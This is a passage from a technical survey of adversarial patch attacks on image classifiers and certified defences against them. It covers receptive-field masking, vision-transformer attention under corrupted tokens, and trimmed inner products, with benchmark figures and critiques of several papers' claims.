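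Small receptive fields alone are not enough. When Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues switched off the masking, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell from 86.7% to 0, while clean accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Masking the strongest window during training also helped, raising certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% with ordinary training to 26.0%.

The best receptive field size depends on the patch and the data. On CIFAR-10 with 8 by 8 patches, shrinking the field from 33 to 9 pixels (measured on enlarged images) raised certified accuracy from 20.6% to 37.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 75.0%. On ImageNette, a 9-pixel field did worse than a 17-pixel field on both measures.

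In its default setting, PatchGuard removes a window from every image, clean or not, and relies on the remaining features to give the right answer. It does not report whether an attack took place.

### Limiting every local score

Metzen and Yatsura also use small receptive fields but make each local score either 0 or 1. A corrupted feature can then take away at most one vote from the true class and add at most one to a wrong class. With this limit, simply adding up the votes is safe. Harris's argument for sparse wiring depends on a similar limit.

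A simple certificate requires the true class to lead by more than twice the number of features that a patch can touch. Metzen and Yatsura improve on this by checking each patch position separately. At each position, the true class's lead among the untouched features must exceed the number of touched ones. An example from Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues shows why this helps. Eleven local predictions in a row read C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is correct and W is wrong, and a patch can corrupt any three neighbours. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than 6, so the simple certificate fails. But any three neighbours include one wrong prediction, so the attacker can flip only two correct ones, which leaves 6 correct against 5 wrong.

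This refinement raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% for a 32 by 32 patch. The network in the table above has r = 17 and s = 4, so a patch of this size can affect at most 12 × 12 of its 56 × 56 features. Metzen and Yatsura reported better results than all earlier defences, but the later version of PatchGuard does better on ImageNet, at 26.0%. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, their method reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy, compared with 57.7% and 84.6% for the best version of PatchGuard.

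That version of PatchGuard classifies vertical bands of the image separately, and this works much less well when the patch is short and wide. Metzen and Yatsura tested an earlier defence based on such bands against 24-pixel patches of different shapes. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high reduced the earlier defence's certified accuracy almost to 0, while their own method stayed at or above 40% for every shape.

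### Transformers that process only part of the image

Giving each run only part of the image also limits the effect of a fault, even if the network mixes all the inputs it receives. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) classifies 224 versions of each image, each showing only one column 19 pixels wide, and takes a vote. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 columns, the same count as before with r = 19 and s = 1. If the winning class leads by more than 100 votes, the patch cannot change the result.

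A vision transformer suits this method because it can drop the tokens of hidden regions, while a convolutional network still processes the blank area. On ImageNet, with the same columns and patch size, a ResNet-50 reached 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy, while the larger of two transformers reached 69.3% and 38.3%. The smaller transformer, which is closer in size to ResNet-50, reached 63.5% and 31.6%, so the gain is not due to size alone.

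PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, hides much less of the image. It uses a set of masks chosen so that every allowed patch is fully covered by at least one mask. The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks.

If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it restores the right label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding a second mask that covers the patch corrects it. The defence can therefore accept a minority label that stays the same under every second mask. This works with any classifier, including those in which every feature depends on the whole image.

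*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that many strong defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Its design runs a network with small receptive fields once and then applies the masks to the resulting features, so only the remaining layers have to run repeatedly. Moving the masks to a later layer saves time but leaves fewer layers that can combine information from distant parts of the image, which lowers accuracy.

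### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

The table gives ImageNet results as percentages for patches covering about 2% of the image. All the defences listed certify that the final label stays correct.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6 | 26.0 | Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues |
| Column votes, transformer | 69.3 | 38.3 | Salman and colleagues |
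| PatchCURE, transformer | 81.4 | 53.4 | Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert* |
| PatchCleanser, transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 | Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask* |
| PatchCleanser with special mask training | 82.4 | 64.9 | Lyu and colleagues |

The undefended transformer in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues reached 84.8% clean accuracy, so the loss from adding a defence has fallen to between 1 and 2.5 points. They report better figures for their own defence, CertMask: 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy. It needs only one round of masks, placed so that six of them cover the patch wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and some label appears exactly six times, CertMask chooses that label. Otherwise it chooses the majority label.

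The paper's four theorems guarantee the coverage but do not prove that this rule finds the right label. A seventh mask that covers nearly all of the patch may also restore the right label. That label then appears seven times, so the rule falls back on the majority and the attacker can win. The 75.5% therefore cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

Detecting a corrupted patch is easier to guarantee than recovering the correct label, because a detector can apply each mask once and raise an alarm if any prediction changes, while recovering the label takes a second mask. For 32-pixel patches, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection for 70.1% of ImageNet images with a transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet. Earlier detectors reached 64.9% and 55.9%, respectively.

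A defender can test the recovery certificates on clean images in advance, but an image that arrives in use may already contain a patch. If the patch has fooled the classifier, masking it changes the prediction, so the usual certificate test fails even when the defence recovers the right label. MRCert, a method by Zhou and colleagues, applies up to four masks and can certify such images. In a test with 16-pixel patches from a real attack, it correctly recovered and certified 35.1% of the images that had fooled the underlying classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. On clean images, however, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches was 39.5%, compared with PatchCURE's 53.4%.

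Masks can also hide the small central symbol that often determines a traffic sign's meaning, such as the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs, depending on the network. Training with pairs of the defence's own masks, placed mostly near the centre, raised this to 53.5% to 60.0%.

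All these figures assume a single patch. PatchCURE can certify an image against two patches only if the predicted label is right under every combination of four masks. Zhou and colleagues found that it could certify only 15.6% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches, and none against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

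## How attention ignores or amplifies a corrupted token

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into one token. Self-attention lets a corrupted patch influence every other token from the first layer on. How strongly it does so depends on the attention weights for the particular image. The corrupted token hardly matters if the other tokens give it almost no weight, but it can outweigh the rest of the image if they give it most of their weight. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) reports both outcomes in the same models. The transformers it tested were more robust than comparable convolutional networks to patches damaged by noise or blur, but less robust to patches designed by an attacker.

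### The only route between tokens

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention step followed by a small dense network (an MLP), plus normalisation steps. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that only attention directly transfers a difference from one position to another, because normalisation and MLPs process each position separately. Their point is about language models, but the vision transformers that Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* have the same parts.

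A corrupted pixel therefore changes only one token at first. The linear map that creates the token is dense, so the fault can reach all of that token's features. Layer normalisation, the usual type in transformers, rescales each token using only that token's features, so it cannot spread a fault across the image, unlike the per-channel normalisation in some convolutional networks.

Many vision transformers add a class token, which starts with no image content, and read the final answer from it. In these models, a fault in a patch can change the answer only if attention carries it to the class token, either directly or through other patches. In language models that generate text from left to right, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so a fault in token 900 of 1,000 can affect only tokens 900 to 1,000.

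### The value path and the weight path

In an attention step, each token i gives every token j a score z_ij, which the network computes from a "query" vector for i and a "key" vector for j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

w_ij = exp(z_ij) / (exp(z_i1) + … + exp(z_in)).

The output for token i is a weighted average of all the tokens' "value" vectors, using these weights. Queries, keys and values are linear maps of the tokens.

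Suppose a fault corrupts one token, and consider the output for a healthy token. The scores among healthy tokens stay the same, so their weights keep the same proportions to one another. Let c be the weighted average of the healthy tokens' values. If the corrupted token's value changes from v to v′ and its weight from w to w′, the output changes from (1 − w)c + wv to (1 − w′)c + w′v′. The difference is exactly the sum of two parts:

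- the value path, w(v′ − v), in which the old weight averages in the corrupted content
- the weight path, (w′ − w)(v′ − c), in which the corruption changes how much weight the token gets

A dense layer or a convolution has only a value path. Attention also has a weight path, which can do harm or prevent it. If w′, the weight on the corrupted token, is close to 0, the output is close to c, the average of the healthy tokens.

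The corrupted token's own output also changes because its altered query gives new scores to every token. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the full formula for small changes, with separate terms for values, keys and queries. The value and key terms affect healthy tokens, and both are proportional to the corrupted token's original weight w, so a small fault in a token with little weight does them little harm. A large fault can exceed this limit because the weight depends exponentially on the score.

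### One corrupted token among 196

A 224 × 224 pixel image is split into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Ignoring the class token, suppose a healthy token gives equal scores to the 195 healthy tokens and a score higher by a to the corrupted one. The corrupted token's weight is then e^a / (e^a + 195). The table also shows the output when all the healthy values are 0 and the corrupted value is 10.

| Score advantage a | Weight of the corrupted token | Output |
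|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0035% | 0.00035 |
| 0 | 0.51% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| 5.3 (ln 195) | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 9.9 |

When all tokens have equal scores, attention dilutes the fault as a plain average would. When the corrupted token's score is 5.3 higher than the others, it gets as much weight as the other 195 tokens combined. Both can happen in the same trained network, so how much attention mixes tokens depends on the input, including the fault itself, as well as on the architecture and the trained weights.

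The weight responds slowly at first. Raising a from 0 to 1 increases it from 0.5% to only 1.4%, while raising a from 5 to 6 increases it from 43% to 67%. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that in most layers of trained vision transformers, the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the gradient therefore works mostly through the values and can miss the much larger effect of a big change in the scores.

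A dense layer can amplify a corruption by at most its largest singular value. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no such limit. In the paper's one-dimensional example, a token with value 0 gives every token the same weight. A small change in that token then moves its output in proportion to the variance of all the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. In practice, normalisation keeps tokens from growing without limit. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) summarises bounds that hold within a limited range of inputs and grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs.

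### What it takes to attract every token

A corrupted token can dominate an attention step only if nearly all the other tokens give it a high score. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this with random tokens, letting an attacker change only one. The attacker succeeded if at least 95% of the tokens gave the changed one a weight of 0.99 or more. A smaller change was enough when the query and key weights were larger, the vectors had more dimensions, or the average token was further from zero.

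The last condition matters because it separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so moving one key towards the query cluster raises its score with every query. If the clusters overlap, moving a key closer to some queries takes it further from others.

Trained networks seem to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query–key matrix in the first layer was 0.80 at random initialisation. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and 175 in DeiT-B, a version trained differently. In the sixth layer, the values were 4.8 and 29. Staats and colleagues also found strong amplification in the query matrices of language models. But large weights alone do not determine how attention is distributed. *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (Bao, Hataya and Karakida, 2024) analyses a simplified model in which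 attention settles on a few tokens when the eigenvalues of the query–key matrix have a nonzero mean and a small variance.

Random damage is unlikely to move a key far towards the query cluster. In a space with 64 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about an eighth of its length along any given direction, and it is as likely to point away from the cluster as towards it. This simplified account explains how attention can withstand noise but fail against a designed patch. However, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), uniform backgrounds and other uninformative patches often attract excess attention in vision transformers even without an attack. A peak in the attention map is therefore weak evidence of an attack on its own.

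### Natural and adversarial patches in matched networks

Comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks often mix the effects of architecture and training. Gu and colleagues show this with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. When the network was trained with weight standardisation, a single adversarial patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation raised this to 71.1% but hardly changed clean accuracy.

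For their main comparison, they therefore trained two ResNets with the same settings as two DeiT transformers. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and 79.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 25 million and 78.8% for ResNet50. The smaller pair is less closely matched. DeiT-tiny has 5 million parameters and 72.2% accuracy, while ResNet18 has 12 million and 69.4%.

The researchers damaged randomly chosen patches with 15 types of natural corruption, such as noise and blur, each at its highest severity. They used 10,000 images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. In a separate test, an attacker with full knowledge of the network could set the pixels in one to four patches to any valid values. All the patches lined up with the transformer's token grid. The table shows fooling rates, the percentage of initially correct predictions that became wrong.

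| Corrupted patches, out of 196 | DeiT-small | ResNet50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, natural | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 96, natural | 7.4 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 31.6 |
| 160, natural | 22.1 | 43.4 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| 196, natural | 38.9 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 61.3 |
| 1, adversarial | 61.5 | 30.6 | 63.3 | 39.4 |
| 2, adversarial | 95.4 | 59.3 | 95.8 | 73.8 |
| 4, adversarial | 100 | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 |

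A single designed patch covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small more often than natural damage to the entire image did, while the reverse was true for ResNet50. The transformers were also more vulnerable when the attacker needed a specific wrong label. One patch produced that label on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50.

The results on natural corruption are limited evidence about sparse corruption, because neither type of network lost much accuracy with only four damaged patches. The transformers had their clearest advantage with 96 or 160 damaged patches, when about half the image or more was corrupted. The advantage shrank when all 196 were damaged, which makes sense if attention helps by shifting weight to clean patches, since none remained. DeiT-small still did 11 points better than ResNet50 in that case, so part of its advantage must have another source.

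### Evidence that the weights are responsible

Gu and colleagues looked for the mechanism in gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The adversarial patch covered 0.5% of the image. For the wrong class the network chose, the patch accounted for 2.21% of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.55% in ResNet50. The image's most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in 9.63% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet50.

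These figures support the idea that the patch attracts attention, but only indirectly. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, not attention weight, and almost 98% of DeiT-small's total gradient still lay outside the patch. Maps that combine the attention weights of all layers also showed attention shifting towards adversarial patches. For natural damage, the maps showed less attention to damaged patches that covered the main object, while damaged patches in the background were sometimes slightly distracting. The maps are example images, without an overall measurement.

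Comparing transformers with an all-MLP mixer isolates the cause better, because the mixer also connects all the tokens but uses fixed weights. One adversarial patch fooled the mixer on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as for ResNet50 and half the rate for DeiT-small. Connecting all the tokens is therefore not enough to produce the transformers' weakness. The architectures differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the weakness comes from attention weights, which depend on the input.

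### Where the patch lies and how it fits the grid

Patch position had little effect on the transformers. The ResNets were most vulnerable to patches near the centre, even when the main object was in a corner. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more units of a convolutional network, which fits the effective receptive field argument that central pixels have more routes to the output.

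Placing the adversarial patch in a corner of the image makes a ResNet look safer than it is, so comparisons with vision transformers are less fair. In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, moving the patch from the top-left corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it classified correctly under attack, from 49.0% to 31.1%. ViT-B's robust accuracy was close to zero in both positions.

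A patch's alignment with the token grid matters much more in a transformer than in a ResNet. Gu and colleagues shifted patches that had fooled a network, without redesigning them. The patches still fooled DeiT-tiny in about 29% of cases after a shift of 16 pixels, to the neighbouring grid position, but in only about 2.5% after a shift of one pixel. For ResNet18, the rate stayed below 1% in both cases.

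An attacker can instead design a patch for an arbitrary position from the start. Such patches fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, down from 61.5% for an aligned patch, and DeiT-small remained more vulnerable than ResNet50. An unaligned patch usually overlaps two or four tokens but covers none of them completely. It corrupts more tokens but does less damage, so the number of corrupted tokens is a poor measure of harm.

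Shrinking the patch has a similar effect. Lovisotto and colleagues found that when they reduced a patch that filled one token to a quarter of its area, robust accuracy rose from 13.1% to 65.3% for DeiT-B and from 0.1% to 50.1% for ViT-B.

### Attacks that target the weights

Estimates of a transformer's robustness depend heavily on whether the attack exploits the weight path. Lovisotto and colleagues compared several attacks that could change one 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top-left corner of the image. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, in percent. "Large" means the model receives 384 by 384 pixel images, so the patch covers only 0.17% of the image.

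| Attack | ResNet50 | DeiT-B | ViT-B | ViT-B, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Random search without gradients | 70.8 | 57.3 | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| Gradient attack on the output | 55.1 | 36.0 | 13.5 | 31.2 |
| Improved gradient attack | 49.0 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| The same, also targeting attention to the patch | – | 13.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

ViT-B keeps more than half of its accuracy under random search but almost none under the strongest attack. However, targeting attention directly adds little to the drop for DeiT-B, and the improved gradient method accounts for much of the total drop in every transformer. The weight path matters, but these results do not show that it causes all of the weakness.

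An experiment with DETR, an object detector that feeds convolutional features into a transformer, shows more clearly how far attention can carry a fault. The researchers put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near one corner and did not count objects that largely overlapped it. In one version of DETR, mean average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 54.4 to 2.1. An attack that only redirected attention in the first transformer layer, without considering the detector's output, was equally effective. In another version, the score fell from 53.0 to 21.0, and redirecting attention alone lowered it to 29.5.

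*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also found that corrupting one patch harms transformers more than ResNets. On 2,500 ImageNet images, robust accuracy was 6.25% for DeiT-S (the same design as DeiT-small) and 24.00% for ResNet-50. These figures correspond to fooling rates of roughly 90% and 70%, so the attack was much stronger against both networks than that of Gu and colleagues. The largest pair had almost the same robust accuracy, 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. When the attack also targeted attention, DeiT-B fell to 19.0%.

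The ranking changed when Fu and colleagues limited how far each pixel in the patch could move. With a limit of 8/255, DeiT-S had 66.8% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 51.2%. At 64/255 they were nearly level, and at 128/255 DeiT-S had fallen to 14.5% and ResNet-50 to 24.6%. The softmax may explain this, since a small change barely alters a token's weight while a large one can make the token dominant. The ranking also reverses if the attacker scatters the same number of changed pixels over many patches.

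But in Gu and colleagues' matched networks, even weak patches fooled the transformers more often than the ResNets. With a limit of about 8/255, one patch fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet50 on 2.9%. For the smaller pair, the rates were 11.2% and 3.1%. Fu and colleagues used the official DeiT and ResNet models, which were trained differently, so some of the advantage they found for transformers against weak changes may come from training.

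Recent tests give very different success rates because they assume different attackers. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic adversarial patches, reports that those designed for convolutional networks fooled transformer classifiers at rates from 40% to almost 100%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.71% against ViT-B/16 and 58% against SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. A rate below 1% could reflect real resistance, but it is also typical of a small patch designed for another model. When Gu and colleagues transferred one-token patches between networks, at most 2.2% still worked. Neither result therefore contradicts the finding that a transformer is highly vulnerable to a patch designed for it.

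### Smoothing the weights

Gu and colleagues propose dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. This makes the weights more equal, so a single token is less likely to dominate. In the example with 196 tokens, T = 2 reduces the weight of a corrupted token with a score advantage of 5.3 from 50% to 6.7%. The attacker would need an advantage of 10.5 to get half the weight.

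In their tests, several temperatures improved robustness against adversarial patches and rarely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. They show the size of the improvement only in a graph. Smoothing helped DeiT and LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but made little difference to Swin, a transformer with local attention.

A fixed temperature makes domination harder but does not rule it out. It also weakens attention's ability to ignore damaged tokens. If natural corruption affects 160 of 196 tokens and lowers their scores by 3, those tokens together receive 18% of the weight, compared with 82% if all scores were equal. With T = 2, their share rises to 50%. The tests of smoothing covered clean images and adversarial patches, where this weakness would not appear.

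Another defence, *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), adds a median filter to a transformer to suppress suspicious regions. The paper reports 79.8% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 46.3% under four simultaneous patches, each covering 1% of the image. Unlike the certified accuracies given earlier, the 46.3% figure applies only to the attack tested.

### Hidden patches

Hiding a patch removes information but adds no signal designed to mislead the model. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, set randomly chosen patches to zero and measured accuracy on ImageNet. With half of the patches hidden, DeiT-S classified 70% of images correctly, while ResNet50 scored 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-B scored 37% with 90% of the patches hidden.

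The features differed similarly. With half the patches hidden, the final class token in DeiT-B had an average correlation of 0.77 with its value on the complete image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet50's last features. Attention in the early layers covered the whole image, while attention in later layers concentrated on the visible patches. This is direct evidence that attention can give damaged tokens less weight.

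The gap in accuracy probably exaggerates the effect of architecture. The ResNet50 that Gu and colleagues trained with DeiT's settings kept more than half of its correct predictions even when natural damage covered 160 of 196 patches. The two tests are not equivalent, because damaged patches can retain some information that black ones lack, but training plausibly explains part of the gap. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), convolutional networks handled occlusion better after training on images with patches pasted in from other images, which narrowed the gap with transformers.

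*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) made a similar comparison using models trained on paired images and text. The transformers and convolutional networks had similar accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when small obstructions were scattered over the image. Training also affected the results.

Other work supports the same distinction between natural and adversarial changes. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which matched training removed the transformers' advantage against adversarial attacks, including texture patches, but not against natural shifts in the data. However, when Bhojanapalli and colleagues corrupted whole images, transformers trained on 1.3 million images were less robust than similar ResNets, while those trained on much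 larger collections were generally more robust. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that many early claims of superior robustness came from comparing large transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

### Attention within windows

Local attention restores some of the locality that global attention removes. Swin divides the tokens into square windows and computes attention separately in each. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders, and later stages merge neighbouring tokens. A fault therefore spreads gradually, much as it does through a stack of convolutions. In the standard version for 224-pixel images, the last stage has 7 × 7 tokens, all in one window, so attention there is global.

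Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust to one adversarial patch as convolutional networks. They suggest that a patch is less able to control attention because it interacts with different groups of tokens in successive layers. The benefit must come mainly from limiting how many other tokens the patch can reach before the image content has been combined, because dilution within a window cannot explain it. Swin's first tokens cover only 4 by 4 pixels, so a 16 by 16 patch can fill 16 of the 49 tokens in a window and receive a third of the attention weight even with equal scores. One token can also dominate a small window more easily, because it needs a score advantage of only 3.9 to get half the weight among 49 tokens, compared with 5.3 among 196.

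Local attention may be a disadvantage when small changes cover the whole image. Fu and colleagues found Swin and LeViT more vulnerable to such attacks than transformers with global attention, though less vulnerable than comparable convolutional networks. *PatchGuard: Adversarially Robust Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2025), unrelated to the patch defence of the same name, argues that attention over more tokens makes a transformer harder to attack. Its mathematical argument is about the total size of the change needed to shift the output, so it applies best to dense changes, which averaging over many tokens can dilute.

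Deformable attention, which some object detectors use, is local in a different sense. Each token draws on a few positions that the network selects for each input, and no position is shared by all tokens. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) explains that one corrupted token therefore cannot attract every other token. But because the selection depends on the input, an attacker can still influence it. Attackers have done this with two cooperating patches, one that redirects nearby tokens to different positions and another that supplies the misleading content.

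## Why one input can dominate a fully connected unit, and how trimming limits it

A fully connected unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, whereas attention can give an input less weight when the input changes. A fixed weight can shrink an error only by a constant factor, so a large enough error still dominates the output. The ordinary average has the same weakness, as statisticians have long known, and one of their remedies is trimming, which discards the most extreme values before adding up the rest. In small image classifiers, trimming has greatly reduced the harm from attacks on a few pixels.

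### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) traces the idea to Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968. The mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, because one bad value is enough, while the median has a breakdown point of about one half, as *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) explains.

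A trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values, so k corrupted values can move it only a limited distance, but k + 1 can move it without limit. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) puts its breakdown point at roughly the trimmed share. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024) found that beyond that point the error grows linearly with the size of the outliers, much as it does for the plain mean.

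The weighted sum in a fully connected unit is n times the mean of the products of weights and inputs, so it has the same breakdown point as the mean, 1/n. The activation function helps little, since a ReLU sets no upper limit on the output. A function that levels off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, limits the output, but the corrupted input still determines which end the output reaches.

### Dropping the extreme products

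Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, apply trimming to the products inside a unit. Their k-truncated inner product works as follows:

1. Multiply each input by its weight to get the products u_i = w_i x_i.
2. Sort the products from smallest, u_(1), to largest, u_(n).
3. Drop the k smallest and the k largest.
4. Add up the rest: u_(k+1) + … + u_(n−k).

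Suppose a unit has ten inputs and the products are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The table compares the plain sum with the truncated sum for k = 1.

| Products | Plain sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| First product becomes −10 | −7.7 | 1.8 |
| First two products become −10 | −17.9 | −8.4 |

On the clean input, truncation drops the 0.5 and one 0.1. After the first fault, it drops the −10 and the 0.5. The sum loses the original 0.3 and regains the 0.1, so it falls by 0.2. With two faults, truncation drops only one −10, and the other stays in the sum.

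An attacker can do slightly more harm by choosing which product to overwrite. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024) give the exact range of results in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. The lowest is the sum of the n − 2k smallest clean products, and the highest is the sum of the n − 2k largest. Here the range is 1.7 to 2.4. To reach 1.7, the attacker replaces the 0.5 with a large negative value, and truncation drops that value and the 0.4.

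This protection depends on the unit having many inputs. If a unit has k or fewer nonzero weights, its truncated sum is always 0. A dense unit with 1,024 inputs can drop ten from each end and keep 98% of them, but a unit that reads nine pixels cannot drop five from each end. Trimming therefore suits dense layers, whose large fan-in makes them spread faults widely.

Trimming limits how much a fault can affect each unit, but not how many units it affects. It also does not show whether an input is corrupted, because it drops 2k products either way.

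### Theory for two Gaussian classes

The 2021 paper analyses the method in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the n inputs follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. An attacker who knows the label may overwrite any k inputs with any values. The robust error is the probability that some allowed change makes the classifier wrong. Without an attacker, the best classifier takes the sign of the sum of the inputs weighted by Σ⁻¹μ. Delgosha and colleagues scale the problem so that this classifier errs 15.9% of the time.

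The paper gives the robust error of any linear classifier as ½ when k is at least 1. Under its own definition, that figure applies only to a classifier that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer. If a linear classifier uses any input, the attacker can overwrite that input and make every answer wrong, so the robust error is 1.

They also state that every piecewise linear classifier, including any ReLU network, fails completely. This claim is too strong, because the truncated sum is piecewise linear too. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as a + ReLU(b − a), and can sort a list by repeating such comparisons. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to do this.

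Their classifier, FilTrun, first filters out some inputs entirely. It then computes the best weights for the remaining set F and takes the sign of the truncated inner product. If the covariance matrix is diagonal, the inputs are independent within each class, and the strength of input i is ν_i = μ_i/σ_i, its class mean measured in standard deviations. The robust error is then at most

Φ̄(|ν_F| − 16k √(2 ln n) max|ν_F| / |ν_F|) + 1/√(2 ln n).

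Here Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, |ν_F| is the Euclidean length of the strengths in F, and max|ν_F| is the largest of them. Without an attacker or trimming, the error would be Φ̄(|ν_F|). The subtracted term accounts for both. It comes from a lemma showing that the truncated sum of the corrupted input differs from the plain sum of the clean input by at most 8k times the largest clean product. This bound is loose. In the ten-product example it allows a difference of 4, while the true maximum is 0.9.

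The lower bound comes from an attack that erases information one input at a time. If an input's value is more likely under the wrong class, the attacker leaves it alone. If it is more likely under the right class, the attacker keeps it with a probability equal to its density under the wrong class divided by its density under the right class, and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. The input then has the same distribution in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. For a weak input, the attacker makes a change with a probability of only about 0.8|ν_i|.

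To erase a set A of inputs in this way, an attacker almost always needs a budget of at most ln n times the sum of |ν_i| over A. Against this attack, every classifier has an error of at least Φ̄(|ν_rest|) − 1/ln n, where ν_rest contains the strengths of the inputs outside A.

For example, suppose there are a million inputs of equal strength, so each ν_i is 0.001. The attack changes about 800 of them on average, less than 0.1%, and leaves no information about the label. With n equally strong inputs, the threshold lies near √n. As n grows, budgets well below √n become harmless to FilTrun, and budgets well above it reduce every classifier to guessing.

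### What asymptotic optimality means here

For a diagonal covariance matrix, the upper and lower bounds give nearly the same error at budgets that differ by a factor of (ln n)². This factor grows more slowly than any power of n, so if budgets are written as n^α, FilTrun tolerates the same α as the best possible classifier in the limit.

The result describes growth rates, so constants matter at realistic input sizes. At n = 1,000,000, the factor (ln n)² is about 190. With equal strengths and a single corrupted input, the upper bound on the error is 37%. At n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound rises to 81%, which is worse than the error rate from guessing. The theory supports trimming as a principle but does not guarantee a classifier's accuracy on images of this size.

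Filtering matters when a small group of inputs carries much of the signal, because an attacker can overwrite the whole group by changing only a few inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs form blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and every block carries an equal share of the signal. The best classifier ignores the small blocks in advance. Its error then rises gradually as the attacker changes more inputs, from 15.9% to 24% at about n^(1/4) inputs and to 50% at about √n.

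Another example in the paper overstates the need for filtering. One input has strength n^(−1/3) and the others have strengths of about n^(−1/2). The paper states that keeping the strong input lowers the tolerable budget from about n^(1/2) to about n^(1/3). This loss comes from the cautious lemma, which treats every corrupted input as if it could do as much damage as the strongest. Under the exact range from 2024, the strong input adds at most its own product to the damage, and that product becomes negligible as n grows.

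### Correlated inputs remain an open problem

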